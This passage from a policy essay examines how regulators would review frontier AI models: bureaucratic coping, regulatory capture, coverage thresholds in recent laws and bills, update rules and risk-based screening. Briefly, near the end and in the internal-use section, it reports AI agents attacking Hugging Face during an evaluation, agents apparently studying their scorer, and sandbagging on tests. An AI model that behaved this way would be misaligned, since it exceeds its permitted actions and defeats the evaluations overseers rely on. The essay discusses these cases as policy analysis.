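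New agencies often do the reverse and look for clients, because they have to prove they deserve next year's budget. This may be relevant to CAISI and UK AISI, which both publicise how many evaluations they have done. An agency that justifies its budget by the number of evaluations it completes has a reason to prefer many short reviews to a few long ones.

Officials also **process cases by routine**. Lipsky cites an observer who found that one court handled 72 per cent of its cases in a minute or less. Legal aid lawyers responsible for 80 to 100 clients might be working actively on only a dozen. An AI tester might do the same by running identical automated questions on every model, or by listing eight models as "under review" while examining one. Routine treats developers alike and makes results comparable, but it misses dangers that the standard questions don't cover. Dividing the work among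 specialists can make this worse, because a biology tester and a cyber tester may each clear a model without anyone asking what an agent could do with both skills.

A third response is to **favour easy cases**. The sociologist Peter Blau observed an employment agency where managers began to judge performance by the share of people placed in jobs, and counsellors shifted their effort to people who were easy to place. Suppose a reviewer has a month to examine either four familiar models, at a week each, or one unusual agent. If managers count completed reviews, examining the familiar models looks four times as productive, so the agent waits even though it probably needs the review more.

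Finally, officials **redefine the goal** so that they can reach it. Lipsky describes public defenders who push a few cases to trial, settle the rest as best they can, and judge themselves by the cases they took to trial. Boston's housing inspectors had to try more than once to reach a tenant who had complained, but could drop the case after three failures. Some became adept at telephoning when the tenant was likely to be out. A model reviewer could stop asking whether a model is dangerous and ask instead whether the developer ran the tests it had promised. The reviewer can answer the second question from the file in an afternoon, and may come to regard it as the real job.

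### What studies of coping have found

Lipsky argues from observation and other people's case studies, so his book can't show how common each response is. *Coping During Public Service Delivery* (Tummers, Bekkers and colleagues, 2015) is a systematic review of the research from 1981 to 2014. It found that the type of profession, the amount of work and the degree of discretion were important for understanding how frontline workers cope.

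They also sorted ways of coping into three families, which the *Final Report Summary* on CORDIS, the European Union's research database, illustrates with examples. Workers move towards clients when they work overtime or bend rules to help them. They move away when they tell people the office is busy and ask them to come back tomorrow. They move against clients when they impose rigid rules. According to the summary, most workers moved towards their clients under stress, contrary to the stereotype of the lazy bureaucrat. That conclusion is probably a little too strong, because a review of published studies counts what researchers chose to report.

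A more recent review of 165 studies, *Revisiting coping mechanisms on the street-level* (2025), found that most coping behaviours were associated with features of the organisation and its environment, while most were not associated with personal characteristics. These are associations, but they suggest that hiring more conscientious testers would change coping behaviour less than reducing the caseload or changing what managers measure.

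There is also some quantitative evidence on favouring easy cases. Tummers (2015), in *The effect of coping on job performance*, found that workers who prioritised motivated clients tended to perform better. The association was weaker among experienced workers, whose skills let them get results with difficult clients too. If this holds for AI testers, an agency that relies on short-term staff would be especially inclined to favour cooperative developers.

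The finding that officials help their clients is less reassuring in a safety agency than in a school. A teacher's client is the pupil, who gains when the teacher stays late. A model reviewer works with the developer every day, but not with the people the law protects. Working through a weekend to meet the developer's launch date harms nobody, but the reviewer might also help by excusing a missing test, which puts the public at risk.

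### When the client is a powerful company

Many clients of the offices Lipsky studied were poor people with nowhere else to go, and an office lost little by disappointing them. Frontier developers, by contrast, can hire lawyers and complain to ministers, know more about their models than anyone in government, and will be back with another model in a few months.

Leonardi, Paraciani and Raspanti (2021), in *A strategy is necessary. The policy–client conflict within different relational asymmetries*, reanalysed interviews and field notes from three Italian services and compared how officials treat weak and strong clients. In Turin's night shelters, where staff controlled access to scarce beds, workers disciplined homeless people or cited the rules to them, and the researchers saw no negotiation. In Tuscany's public job centres, staff helped employers to recruit. Employers could stop using the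 service at any time, and its results depended on how many people employers hired. Staff often negotiated with employers and sometimes broke the rules for them. One described sending candidates' CVs before the closing date, which broke a rule meant to give all applicants an equal chance.

CAISI and UK AISI resemble the job centres, since they need developers' cooperation and have no legal means of keeping it. A mandatory duty would change that, and the third Italian service, the labour inspectorate in Bologna, gives some idea how. Its inspectors mediated between workers and employers, and could threaten an uncooperative company with a full inspection. When they overlooked something, it was to help the weaker side, and the researchers observed no decision that favoured an employer. The comparison is exploratory, since it covers only 13 job-centre staff and six inspectors and uses data collected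 for other purposes. But it suggests that officials are firmer with strong clients when they have a credible sanction.

So Lipsky's predictions carry over unevenly:

- Routine processing and redefined goals should survive the move to AI review, because they come from workload and poor measurement rather than from the client's poverty.
- Favouring easy cases should survive too, but the easy cases will often be those of large companies that know the procedure and send complete files.
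- Paperwork won't deter a company that spends billions on training models, though it might deter a small one. A reviewer who wants fewer cases from the largest developers would do better to interpret the coverage rule narrowly.
- Indifference to complaints is the least likely to survive. A developer whose launch is late will make sure that the agency's superiors hear about it.

Theories of regulatory capture explain what happens with clients like these better than Lipsky does. Capture means that an agency comes to put the interests of the industry it regulates ahead of the public's, which can happen without bribery. A lenient decision may be worth a great deal to one company, while the added risk is spread over millions of people who don't know about it, so the agency hears mostly from the company. Reviewers also depend on developers for information, and some will hope to work for them.

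Capture and overload can lead to the same decision, such as clearing a model based on the developer's own summary. Shortcuts caused by overload should become more common in busy months and affect most developers, while leniency caused by capture should continue in quiet months and may favour particular companies. The difference matters because more staff would help with overload but could leave a captured agency as lenient as before. In practice the two probably reinforce each other, because a tired reviewer has more reason to accept the developer's account.

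Reviewers have power over developers too. According to a study published by the Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS), companies' incentives to follow agency guidance include the need for prior approval and the wish to maintain a relationship with the agency. A developer that needs permission to release its next five models has a reason to accommodate a reviewer's requests now. It would have much less reason if it only had to submit a file.

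Lipsky's focus on frontline staff is another poor fit for AI review, where officials well above the testers may do much of the rationing. *Street-Level Bureaucracy, Management and the Corrupted World of Service* criticises him for leaving out the discretion of senior managers, who can worsen the confusion and shortage of resources their staff face. There are only a few frontier releases a month, so each one matters enough for a minister to get involved. Administration officials, not testers, stopped CAISI's public reports and issued the Fable 5 directive.

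### Unclear goals and open conflict

Officials' discretion also depends on how clear the policy is and how much people disagree over it. Matland's 1995 article, *Synthesizing the Implementation Literature*, combines these two factors in an ambiguity-conflict model that sorts policies into four cells. The illustrations from AI review below do not come from the article.

| | Low conflict | High conflict |
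|---|---|---|
| **Low ambiguity** | *Administrative implementation.* Officials know what to do and mainly need the resources. Example: registering every model above a fixed amount of training computation. | *Political implementation.* The aim is clear but contested, so power decides the outcome. Example: banning release until a model passes a specified test that developers oppose. |
| **High ambiguity** | *Experimental implementation.* People broadly agree but don't know what works, so results vary with circumstances. Example: UK AISI's voluntary testing. | *Symbolic implementation.* People disagree about a vague aim, and the strength of local coalitions decides what happens. Example: a duty to block "unacceptable" models, with no agreed test. |

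Mandatory review of frontier models, with a power to block release, would for now belong in the symbolic cell. Ambiguity is high because experts have no agreed measure of when a model is safe enough, and a test that works on this year's models may miss what next year's can do. Conflict is high because a blocked release could cost a developer a lot of money, and because critics fear that officials would use the power against political opponents. Testing is less contested than blocking. OpenAI's own blueprint accepts mandatory evaluation eventually, so mandatory testing without a power to block would sit closer to the experimental cell.

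*Symbolic implementation* notes that the strength of local coalitions shapes the outcome in the symbolic cell. For AI review, this would probably mean that some risks are examined more deeply than others. Nuclear risks might get thorough attention because government laboratories already have specialists and secure facilities. A newer risk, such as an agent that evades its operators' controls, might get much less if no established agency sees it as its responsibility.

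Lawmakers could reduce the ambiguity by writing the tests into the statute, but that may increase the conflict. Lipsky points out that legislatures often pass unresolved disputes on to an agency. A vague standard such as "reasonable safety" can win votes from people who would never agree on a number. A clear test can also measure the wrong thing. China's pass mark, for example, is easy to administer but mostly covers prohibited content.

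### The case against going by the book

In *Going by the Book* (1982), Eugene Bardach and Robert Kagan took a more favourable view of flexible officials than the account so far, in which rationing looks like a failure to carry out the law. They argued that rigid enforcement wastes effort and breeds resistance. *The Politics of “Regulatory Unreasonableness”* (1983) is a review essay on the book.

Both problems could easily arise in AI review. Suppose the law requires a full set of chemical-weapons tests for every new model, and a developer submits a small coding model with no more knowledge of chemistry than its predecessor. A team that can complete three reviews a month would use up to a third of its capacity confirming what it already expected, while a more dangerous model waited for review. A sensible official would shorten the coding model's review if the statute allowed it, and calling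 that a breach of duty seems to miss the law's purpose.

Resistance from developers may be the larger problem. Testers learn a lot from what developers volunteer, including early versions of a model and the results of failed internal tests. If the agency treats every disclosed flaw as a violation, the developer's lawyers will start to decide what the testers see, and the company can then comply with the letter of the law while telling the agency very little.

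However, flexibility works only if the official has good information and some independence. In the coding example, the official already knows that the model's chemistry hasn't improved, but often the only way to know that is to run the test. The official also needs a sanction to threaten. The Bologna inspectors could offer employers an easy settlement because the alternative was a full inspection, whereas a reviewer with no sanction has little to offer in return for cooperation. An outsider who sees that an official skipped a test can't tell whether the reason was good judgment, a backlog or a wish to please the developer.

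Bardach and Kagan's argument is strongest for models that the developer continues to control, since officials who excuse a test by mistake can still order it later. It is much weaker just before a developer publishes a model's weights. A wasted week of testing then matters little compared with excusing a test by mistake, because the agency can't correct that mistake once the weights are public.

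## Which models and updates the duty covers

The coverage rule is the legal test for which models, updates and uses need a review. Developers usually apply it to their own models, and officials then decide how closely to examine the models that reach them. If a developer concludes that a model falls outside the rule, officials may never learn that the model exists.

### Four kinds of test

Lawmakers have used or proposed tests based on training computation, the developer's revenue or spending, the model's measured capabilities, and official designation. The tests proposed in Congress have already changed once. In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan published a discussion draft, the Great American AI Act. In July, they turned one part of it into a bill, according to the Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*. That bill, the House of Representatives'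 *FRONTIER Act* (2026), sets different thresholds for different duties.

| Rule | What brings a model or developer within it |
|---|---|
| EU AI Act, systemic-risk duties | More than 10^25 training operations, or designation by the Commission |
| California SB 53, heavier duties | More than 10^26 operations and annual revenue above $500 million |
| June 2026 draft, licensed outside assessors | More than 10^26 operations and revenue above $500 million |
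| FRONTIER Act, safety framework and annual audit | More than 10^26 operations; over 36 months, revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion spent on AI development |
| FRONTIER Act, licensed outside assessors | More than 10^26 operations; over 36 months, revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion spent on AI development |
| US executive order of June 2026 | A score on a classified cyber benchmark, if the developer opts in |

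**Training computation** is the easiest test to apply. California's count includes fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as well as the first large training run. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), outside analysts thought that only a few models exceeded the threshold at the time. The count leaves out the computation a model uses while it is working. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for independent checks of AI companies, points out that this computation has become more important relative to the first training run. Suppose a developer trains a model with 8 × 10^25 operations, just under California's threshold, and lets it work on each problem for hours. The threshold would exclude this model even though it might be better at breaking into networks than a covered model that answers in seconds.

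**Revenue** tests protect small companies. A California committee added a $100 million revenue test to SB 53 to avoid over-burdening smaller startups, according to a California Assembly analysis. A later Assembly analysis records that legislators raised the figure to $500 million and removed the Attorney General's power to adjust which developers the law covers. A state department now makes yearly recommendations to the legislature instead. The weakness of a revenue test is that a startup could raise $15 billion, spend it all on one model, sell nothing and still fall outside California's heavier duties. It would also escape the FRONTIER Act's outside assessors, despite spending well over $10 billion, because that bill has a revenue test too.

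Capability tests measure dangerous abilities directly, but no one knows whether a model needs a review until someone has tested it properly. The tests can also flag harmless models. For example, reviewers might spend a month on a model that scored well on a cyber benchmark only because its training data contained the answers.

**Designation** lets officials correct for what a formula misses. The European Commission can designate a model as posing systemic risk even if its training used fewer than 10^25 operations, and the developer of a model above that figure can argue that it poses no such risk. But officials can't designate a model they don't know about. A small company building tools for drug discovery could publish the weights of a dangerous biology model before the Commission had heard of it.

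Combining tests can narrow or widen the duty's coverage, depending on whether a model must meet all of them or only one. If a law requires both high computation and high revenue, a model that falls short on either is exempt. Brundage and colleagues suggest several thresholds, any one of which would be enough, so that a specialised model with poor general scores could still be covered. That catches more dangerous models but also leads to more unnecessary reviews.

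Thresholds also become outdated. Under the FRONTIER Act, a Commerce Department official would review them at least every two years, taking account of improvements in algorithms and hardware, but could only raise them. Better algorithms are a reason to lower them. If the computation needed for a given capability halved every year, a model that takes 10^26 operations today would take 2.5 × 10^25 in two years.

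The move from draft to bill also narrowed coverage. The June draft would have required every large developer with revenue above $500 million to hire a licensed assessor, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Discussion Draft)*. The bill's threshold of $5 billion over 36 months averages about $1.7 billion a year. Large developers below it would still need an annual outside audit, but the auditor would check whether the company had followed its own safety framework, not whether the framework was good enough. An enacted law may still leave coverage partly open. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) lists which companies to cover among the choices California faces in carrying out SB 53.

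### What happened when a merger threshold rose

Merger law offers unusually good evidence of what happens to cases just outside a coverage rule. Companies planning a large merger in the United States must first notify the antitrust agencies. Congress raised the main notification threshold from $15 million to $50 million, effective February 2001. The agencies could still investigate and challenge smaller mergers, but they no longer received notice of them.

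Thomas Wollmann (2019), in *Stealth Consolidation*, compared newly exempt deals with larger ones that still required notification, and compared mergers between competitors with other mergers. Investigations of newly exempt deals fell almost to zero, while the number of these deals that were between competitors rose sharply. Wollmann attributes effectively all of that rise to companies responding to the reduced scrutiny. Notifications to the agencies fell from 4,926 transactions in fiscal 2000 to 1,187 in fiscal 2002, according to the Federal Trade Commission's annual reports, partly because mergers slumped.

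The finding is relevant to AI for two reasons. Officials kept all their legal powers over exempt deals but rarely used them, because nobody told them which deals to examine. Companies also changed their behaviour, so an estimate of a threshold's effect based on past behaviour would have been too low.

The comparison with mergers is weaker for the best-known developers, because a new flagship model from OpenAI or Google makes the news the same day, while a small merger can pass unnoticed. A developer also gives up some capability by staying under a computation limit, whereas a company can often stay under a merger-size limit by buying a smaller rival. The merger evidence fits obscure developers and models used only inside a company much better. It also suggests that developers will look for easy ways to stay exempt, and the easiest may be to call a new model an update.

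### When an update needs a new review

Most laws and bills deal with updates through the idea of a "substantial modification", but they give the words different meanings.

The EU AI Act applies the term "substantial modification" to high-risk systems, such as software for screening job applicants. It means an unplanned change after launch that affects the system's compliance with the Act or alters its intended purpose. Under the Commission's July 2025 guidelines for general-purpose models, a company that modifies someone else's model takes on a provider's duties if the modification uses more than a third of the computation used to train the original. Later training by the original developer counts as part of the same model's life, so the developer's existing duties continue.

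A threshold of one third is high for safety purposes, because fine-tuning a published model to stop refusing dangerous requests may take only a tiny fraction of the original computation. The model can then become much more dangerous without anyone new having a duty to assess it.

According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* (2026), California, New York and Illinois require a new public report when a developer releases a substantially modified frontier model, and the June draft largely copied this requirement. California asks large developers to explain in their safety frameworks how they decide that a modification is substantial, so a developer can set itself a lenient test and comply with it. New York's law lets officials make rules, which could include a common standard.

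The FRONTIER Act instead defines a substantial modification as a significant change in how the developer deploys a model, such as adding a feature, letting customers fine-tune it or releasing its weights. The change must also be one that "necessitates" an assessment of catastrophic risk. This is nearly circular, since a developer would have to judge the risk to find out whether it had to assess it. The Commerce Department would have 180 days after enactment to write criteria, so officials would write most of the rule's content.

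The definition also leaves a gap around retraining. If a developer trains a model further and puts it behind the same interface, customers get a more capable model but the form of deployment hasn't changed. The developer would still owe a report if the result counted as a "new" frontier model, but the bill doesn't define "new". The same question would arise under the American AI Security Act, which uses the same term.

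### Danger without a release or a retrained model

A rule triggered by release may not cover a model that its developer uses only internally. Such a model can still cause harm, as when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a company evaluation. Under the FRONTIER Act, "deploy" means making a model available to a third party, excluding access given mainly to develop or evaluate the model. A developer could therefore use a new model for its own research without publishing the report required before a launch. It could perhaps also give the model to many outside "testers" without publishing the report.

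The bill addresses internal use elsewhere. Large developers would send the government summaries of their internal-use risk assessments, normally every three months, and licensed assessors would cover internal use at the very largest companies. But a model could cause harm on its first day of use, well before the next summary is due.

**Open-weight release** creates the opposite problem. The model may already have passed review as a hosted service, and publishing its weights doesn't change them, so a test based on retraining would find no modification. Yet users can now remove the safeguards. The FRONTIER Act sensibly names the release of weights as an example of a deployment change that can count as substantial.

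New software can also make an unchanged model more capable. Scaffolding, the programs that let a model use tools, keep notes and work for hours, can enable a model that could otherwise only explain an attack to carry it out. The safety chapter of the EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio, Schaake and colleagues, 2025) tells developers to consider the software a model may be integrated into and the computing power available when it runs. It calls for lighter tests at chosen "trigger points", which can include wider user access, more computation at run time or new tools, and these tests can lead to a full assessment.

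This works best when the developer supplies the tools. If an unrelated company builds better scaffolding, the developer has changed nothing and may not know the scaffolding exists. A coverage rule could require the developer to watch for such products and retest its model when one appears, though no developer could track everything its customers build.

### The EU's lighter route for similar models

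Repeating every test on a near copy of a model that was just reviewed may reveal little, so the EU code lets developers reuse earlier assessments that are still appropriate. The code also relaxes some requirements for models judged "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. According to an encyclopedia article, *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, a developer can skip the independent external evaluation otherwise required if it can demonstrate that its model is similarly safe to one already shown to comply with the code. The comparison is based on benchmark performance and architecture. The developer may also be excused from publishing summaries of its safety framework and model report, according to the *Overview of the Code of Practice*.

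The developer must still carry out its own risk assessment, so this lightens the duty without removing it. But outsiders who might want to check the model's similarity would see less of it. China's registration tier works in a comparable way.

American medical-device law shows a risk of relying on similarity. Under the 510(k) route, a manufacturer can sell a new device if the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) finds it "substantially equivalent" to one legally on the market. The new device must have the same intended use, and any technical differences must not raise new kinds of safety questions. The earlier device may also have reached the market by comparison with an even older one. Many of these chains start with devices sold before 1976, when Congress created the system, and the FDA had never systematically assessed most of those devices.

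In *Medical Devices and the Public's Health*, the Institute of Medicine (2011) reviewed 35 years of this practice. It concluded that clearance generally established similarity to an earlier device rather than safety and effectiveness, and recommended replacing the route. According to the Government Accountability Office (2009), the FDA cleared 11,935 of 13,199 submissions through this route for low- and moderate-risk devices between fiscal 2003 and 2007, or 90 per cent. The high clearance rate shows how much depended on the choice of comparison, but it doesn't prove that reviewers were careless, since manufacturers choose what to submit.

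A chain like this could form in AI if each model accepted as similar became the reference for the next. Suppose reviewers fully examine version 1 and find that it completes 40 of 100 network-intrusion tasks. The rule exempts a later version from full review if it completes at most five more tasks than its predecessor. An alternative rule exempts a version if it completes at most ten more tasks than the last fully reviewed version.

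| Version | Tasks completed | Compared with predecessor (limit 5) | Compared with last full review (limit 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | Full review | Full review |
| 2 | 45 | Exempt | Exempt (up 5) |
| 3 | 50 | Exempt | Exempt (up 10) |
| 4 | 55 | Exempt | Full review (up 15) |
| 5 | 60 | Exempt | Exempt (up 5 since version 4) |

Under the first rule, version 5 completes 50 per cent more tasks than version 1, the only version that reviewers examined. The practical difference may be larger. If an attack requires three such tasks in a row, and the chance of success at each is independent of the others, version 1 succeeds 6.4 per cent of the time and version 5 21.6 per cent.

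Measurement error makes the drift harder to notice. If testers give each version a fresh set of 100 tasks, two equally capable versions can easily score ten or more points apart by chance. A real rise of five points from one version to the next would therefore look like noise each time.

The device comparison has limits. The FDA itself decides whether a device is equivalent, whereas the EU code starts from the developer's own judgment. A chain of devices may take decades to form, while an AI developer could release five versions in a year. Both differences make chains more worrying in AI. But testers can cheaply run the same software tasks on every version of a model, and they have no equivalent test for a hip implant that fails only after years inside a patient.

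### Closing the gaps and paying for it

**A cumulative-change test** most directly addresses the chain problem. The table's last column shows a simple version, which adds one full review across the five versions and then resets the baseline. The test works only if someone runs the light tests on every version and keeps the results. A developer that runs them itself has a reason to report 50 instead of 51, so the agency would need to repeat some of them.

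**Re-review at set intervals** needs no agreement on what counts as a substantial update. Licensed assessors under the FRONTIER Act would report at least every six months, and signatories to the EU code reassess their safety frameworks at least every 12 months after launch. Both checks concern the company's risk management more than each model. A developer that updates monthly would release several versions between six-monthly checks, and one of them might contain a dangerous jump in capability. A developer whose harmless model had not changed would still pay for a review that found nothing new.

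Brundage and colleagues propose periodic reviews, additional reviews after major events, and automated monitoring between reviews. Findings would lapse once the assumptions behind them no longer held. The proposal mentions stampr-AI, an early tool that checks a model's public interface for signs that the underlying model has changed. It could reveal an unannounced update, but it couldn't show whether the update mattered or detect one used only inside the company.

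**A call-in power** lets officials demand a review of a model that the ordinary rule exempts. Britain's National Security and Investment Act 2021 gives ministers a similar power over company takeovers. They can call in a deal that nobody reported to them, generally within six months of learning about it and within five years of its completion. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, the June draft would have let CAISI's director order extra audits of large developers after a serious incident or a substantial modification. That power would not have covered developers below the threshold.

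Lawmakers have to define a call-in power clearly. The European Commission called in the American company Illumina's purchase of Grail, a cancer blood test developer, even though the deal fell below the usual revenue thresholds because Grail had no European sales. In 2024 the EU's highest court ruled that the Commission had lacked authority to do so. Wollmann's evidence points to a more ordinary obstacle: officials rarely act on cases nobody reports to them. For a call-in power to work for AI, exempt developers too would need to submit a short notice giving the model's training computation, main test results and planned form of release. The FRONTIER Act's registration scheme would not supply this information, because it applies only to large developers and records the company's owners and contacts rather than its models.

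For small developers, the cost depends largely on which remedy lawmakers choose. At the $930,000 per review estimated earlier for a $100 million agency, full reviews of all five versions in the table would cost $4.65 million, or 9.3 per cent of annual revenue for a company earning $50 million. The cumulative rule would cost $1.86 million, or 3.7 per cent. A short notice would cost far less, unless officials called the model in for review. Khan describes pre-release evaluations and audits as a "tollbooth" for startups entering the frontier tier, and Brundage and colleagues warn that some might give up on launching a product. The EU code allows simpler compliance for small and medium-sized companies, but any reduction in paperwork should depend on the level of risk as well as the size of the company.

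Reviewing every update would cause delays as well as add costs. If each review took 30 days, a developer that improved its model monthly would always have a version under review. It would probably combine its changes into a few large releases, which are harder to test, and delay fixes for newly discovered jailbreaks until then. A rule could let developers install urgent safety fixes immediately and report them afterwards. Officials would then have to check that these updates contained nothing else, because developers would soon learn that calling an update a safety fix avoids the wait.

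## Screening and ranking submissions

Even a narrow coverage rule can bring in more models than testers have time to examine fully. Testers can either give every model the same short review or screen each one quickly and save full reviews for the models that seem most dangerous. The second approach, a form of triage, catches more dangerous models than the first only if the screening is accurate enough.

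### From submission to review track

A screen needs information that officials can get easily. The developer's own test results give some idea of what the model can do. Officials can roughly check those results against the amount of computation used in training, and they should be suspicious if a very large training run produced weak results. The developer's record shows how far to trust its reports. The release plan matters too, especially whether the developer will publish the weights.

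Officials then combine these inputs into a risk score. Regulators in other fields often start by treating risk as probability times impact, according to Black and Baldwin's *Really responsive risk-based regulation* (2010), an analysis of how agencies in several countries set priorities. An AI agency could rate a model's dangerous skills and how widely people could misuse them, each from 1 to 5, and multiply the two ratings. A model with strong hacking skills that only vetted customers can use might score 4 × 2 = 8. A less skilled model whose weights the developer plans to publish might score 3 × 5 = 15 and rank higher.

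The agency may also adjust the score for the developer's precautions. Portugal's environmental regulator multiplied its score for management and controls by three to encourage firms to improve them, while the regulator for England and Wales gave these factors relatively little weight. Two reasonable formulas could therefore put the same AI model on different tracks.

The agency also has to choose the score above which a model gets a full review. Models arrive one at a time, so officials can't rank a whole year's submissions before starting work. They have to guess which cut-off will send about the right number to full review and adjust it as they go. If they raise the cut-off whenever they are busy, a model that would get a full review in a quiet month will get a short one in a busy month.

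Models that score above the cut-off get a full review, and the rest get a short check or none. Some models should get a full review whatever they score, such as any whose weights the developer is about to publish. Models given only the short check also need a route to full review if a tester sees something odd, the developer changes its release plan or an outside researcher reports a flaw. The agency has to keep some time free for these cases so that they don't go to the end of the queue.

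### Two tracks for foreign investment

The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), a group of federal agencies chaired by the Treasury, already uses two tracks to review foreign investments in American businesses for national security risks. An investor can file a short declaration, which CFIUS must answer within 30 days, or a full notice, which starts a 45-day review. After that review, CFIUS can investigate for up to 45 more days, with a 15-day extension in extraordinary circumstances.

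CFIUS's *Annual Report to Congress* for 2025 shows that the committee assessed 140 declarations and cleared 92. It asked for a full notice in 36 cases and could not reach a conclusion in 11, and one investor withdrew. The committee also received 207 full notices and investigated 114. Investors withdrew 61 notices but refiled 51 of them, so there were fewer than 207 separate deals. The President blocked two. Across declarations and notices, CFIUS cleared 67 per cent of cases in the first stage, not counting days lost when government funding lapsed.

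The short track settled about two-thirds of the cases that entered it. This share doesn't measure how well officials screen, because investors mostly choose their own track. Investors from Japan filed 18 declarations and 23 notices in 2025, while investors from China filed five declarations and 33 notices.

Investors have a good reason to sort themselves this way. An investor saves 15 days if a deal that would take 45 days on the full track clears as a declaration, but loses 30 days if CFIUS asks for a full notice instead. On time alone, a declaration is worth filing only if the chance of that request is below one in three. Developers would probably make the same calculation, so an AI agency would receive mostly safe-looking models on its short track even before officials screened anything.

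Two features of the CFIUS system would be useful for AI. Deals that involve critical infrastructure or control by a foreign government go to investigation unless CFIUS determines that they won't harm national security, so officials need a reason to stop early. CFIUS can also call in deals that nobody filed. A third feature would be risky to copy. Once CFIUS clears a deal, it normally can't review it again unless it discovers, for example, a false statement. An AI agency with that rule could not re-examine a model after new tools had made it more dangerous.

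In 2025 the Treasury also began a Known Investor pilot, which collects detailed information from investors before they file. An AI agency could similarly check a developer's security and testing methods once and then spend its time on each new model. CFIUS can learn a lot about a buyer from records and intelligence, and a trustworthy buyer usually remains trustworthy. Vetting a developer would reveal less about the risk, however, because even a trustworthy developer can build a dangerous model without knowing it.

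### When a screen beats equal reviews

A simple example shows how accurate a screen has to be. Suppose an agency receives 100 submissions in a year, close to September's rate of 108, and five of the models are dangerous. It has time for 25 full reviews. A review that gets a share *t* of the full time detects danger with probability

1 − e^(−kt)

The formula assumes that testing finds less per hour as it continues. If a full review (*t* = 1) detects 90 per cent of dangerous models, *k* is about 2.3.

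If the agency reviews all 100 models equally, each gets a quarter of the time of a full review. The chance of detecting a dangerous model is then about 44 per cent, so the agency finds about 2.2 of the five. If it instead screens the submissions and picks 25 for full review, and those 25 include 80 per cent of the dangerous models, four of the five get a full review. A full review detects 90 per cent of dangerous models, so the agency finds 3.6 on average.

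| How the agency uses its time | Dangerous models found, out of 5 |
|---|---|
| 25 full reviews, chosen at random | 1.1 |
| 100 quarter-length reviews | 2.2 |
| 25 full reviews, screen passes 49% of dangerous models | 2.2 |
| 25 full reviews, screen passes 80% | 3.6 |
| 25 full reviews, screen passes all of them | 4.5 |

The two methods tie when the screen sends about 49 per cent of the dangerous models to full review. A random choice would send 25 per cent, so a screen has to do roughly twice as well as chance before it is worth using. Even the screen that catches 80 per cent of the dangerous models sends 21 harmless ones to full review, and their developers will complain about the delay.

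The example ignores the time screening takes. If each screen took a twentieth as long as a full review, screening all 100 models would use up the time for five of the 25 full reviews. The tie also depends on the assumption about early hours. If a danger shows up only after long testing, as it might with an agent that works for days, quarter-length reviews would find fewer than 2.2, and a weaker screen would be enough to match them.

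An agency can also combine the two methods. With a screen that passes 60 per cent, 25 full reviews find 2.7 dangerous models. The agency can raise that to 2.8 by giving each selected model about three-quarters of a full review and dividing the remaining time among the other 75. The gain is tiny, but a tester then looks at every model. With a screen as good as 80 per cent, taking time away from the selected models would lower the total.

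### What officials knew in Gujarat

There is some evidence that officials can target their effort well even with poor information. *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2018) describes a field experiment on pollution inspections, conducted with the environmental regulator in Gujarat, a state in western India. Regulators like this one are understaffed and inspect too rarely, according to the researchers' summary in Microeconomic Insights, *More Precise Regulation can Lower Pollution in India*.

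The experiment roughly doubled the inspection rate for a group of plants, but those plants complied only slightly more. The regulator had to assign the extra visits at random, so officials couldn't send inspectors to the plants they suspected.

Duflo and colleagues thought poor targeting might explain the weak result. They built a model of the regulator's choices and used the experiment to estimate its key quantities. They found that officials concentrated the inspections under their control on the plants they expected to be dirtiest. Those plants might receive ten a year, while half of all plants received fewer than one. In their simulations, the inspections that officials assigned reduced pollution three times more than the same number assigned at random.

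The threefold figure comes from the simulations, so it is less certain than the experiment's direct result. It is still good evidence against a uniform rule, which ignores what officials know. The researchers also found that the regulator's information about pollution was poor, which suggests that a screen can be useful even when it is far from excellent.

The Gujarat result supports giving AI officials some discretion, but it can't show whether their choices would pass the 49 per cent mark. Inspectors can measure the same plant's chimney emissions year after year, but an AI official may see a model only once, before anyone outside the company has used it, and has to predict its dangers mostly from the developer's file.

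### What makes a screen less accurate

Developers supply most of the evidence and save time if the score is low. IGC's *Does improved regulatory enforcement reduce industrial pollution?* describes a separate experiment in Gujarat, in which auditors hired and paid by the plants reported many of them as just meeting pollution limits. If model after model scores just below the cut-off, an AI official should suspect something similar. Rerunning a few of the developer's tests would help, though it would slow the screening.

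A screen that tests only for dangers in chemistry and hacking can't detect others. Suppose it flags 80 per cent of the dangerous models whose dangers it tests for, but only 25 per cent of the rest, which is no better than chance. If a third of dangerous models have dangers it doesn't test for, the screen flags 62 per cent overall, and the agency finds 2.8 dangerous models instead of 3.6. If that share exceeds about 57 per cent, the agency would do better to give every model an equally short review, provided those reviews look for dangers outside the screen's tests.

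A model that recognises a test might perform worse than it can, which researchers call sandbagging. The Hugging Face incident, in which agents seemed to be studying their scorer, makes this plausible. Sandbagging would undermine a quick screen more than a full review, because testers with more time can vary the setting or retrain the model to bring out hidden skills. The screen may record a low score, so the model never reaches the testers who could have found the problem.

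**Developers learn how the score works.** In the earlier scoring example, a developer could promise to limit access at first, receive a low score and open the model to everyone a month later. If 39 per cent of the dangerous models slipped under the cut-off in this way, an 80 per cent screen would lose all its advantage over equal short reviews. Officials could keep the formula secret, but the largest companies submit models often enough to work out much of it. Secrecy would then mainly disadvantage small developers, and it would prevent outside researchers from pointing out the formula's mistakes. Officials would do better to publish the general factors, change the detailed tests often, and screen a model again whenever its developer widens access.

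### Black and Baldwin's criticism

Scoring systems like these are a form of risk-based regulation, in which an agency starts from the dangers it wants to reduce rather than the rules it has to enforce. Black and Baldwin accept that regulators have to set priorities and that a scoring system at least makes those priorities explicit. But they object that reformers treat the score as a technical answer when much of it is political judgment.

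The cut-off score is the clearest example of a policy decision that can look like a technical one. An AI agency that raises it from 12 to 15 has decided to let more models be released after a short check, but on paper it has only changed a number. Black and Baldwin argue that important policy decisions are often hidden this way, especially in thresholds and categories. Internal politics can affect the scores too. In The Regulatory Review's interview *Risk-Based Regulatory Regimes*, the interviewee says that each division of a regulator is likely to call its own area high risk because that attracts resources. An AI agency's biology and cyber teams could easily do the same.

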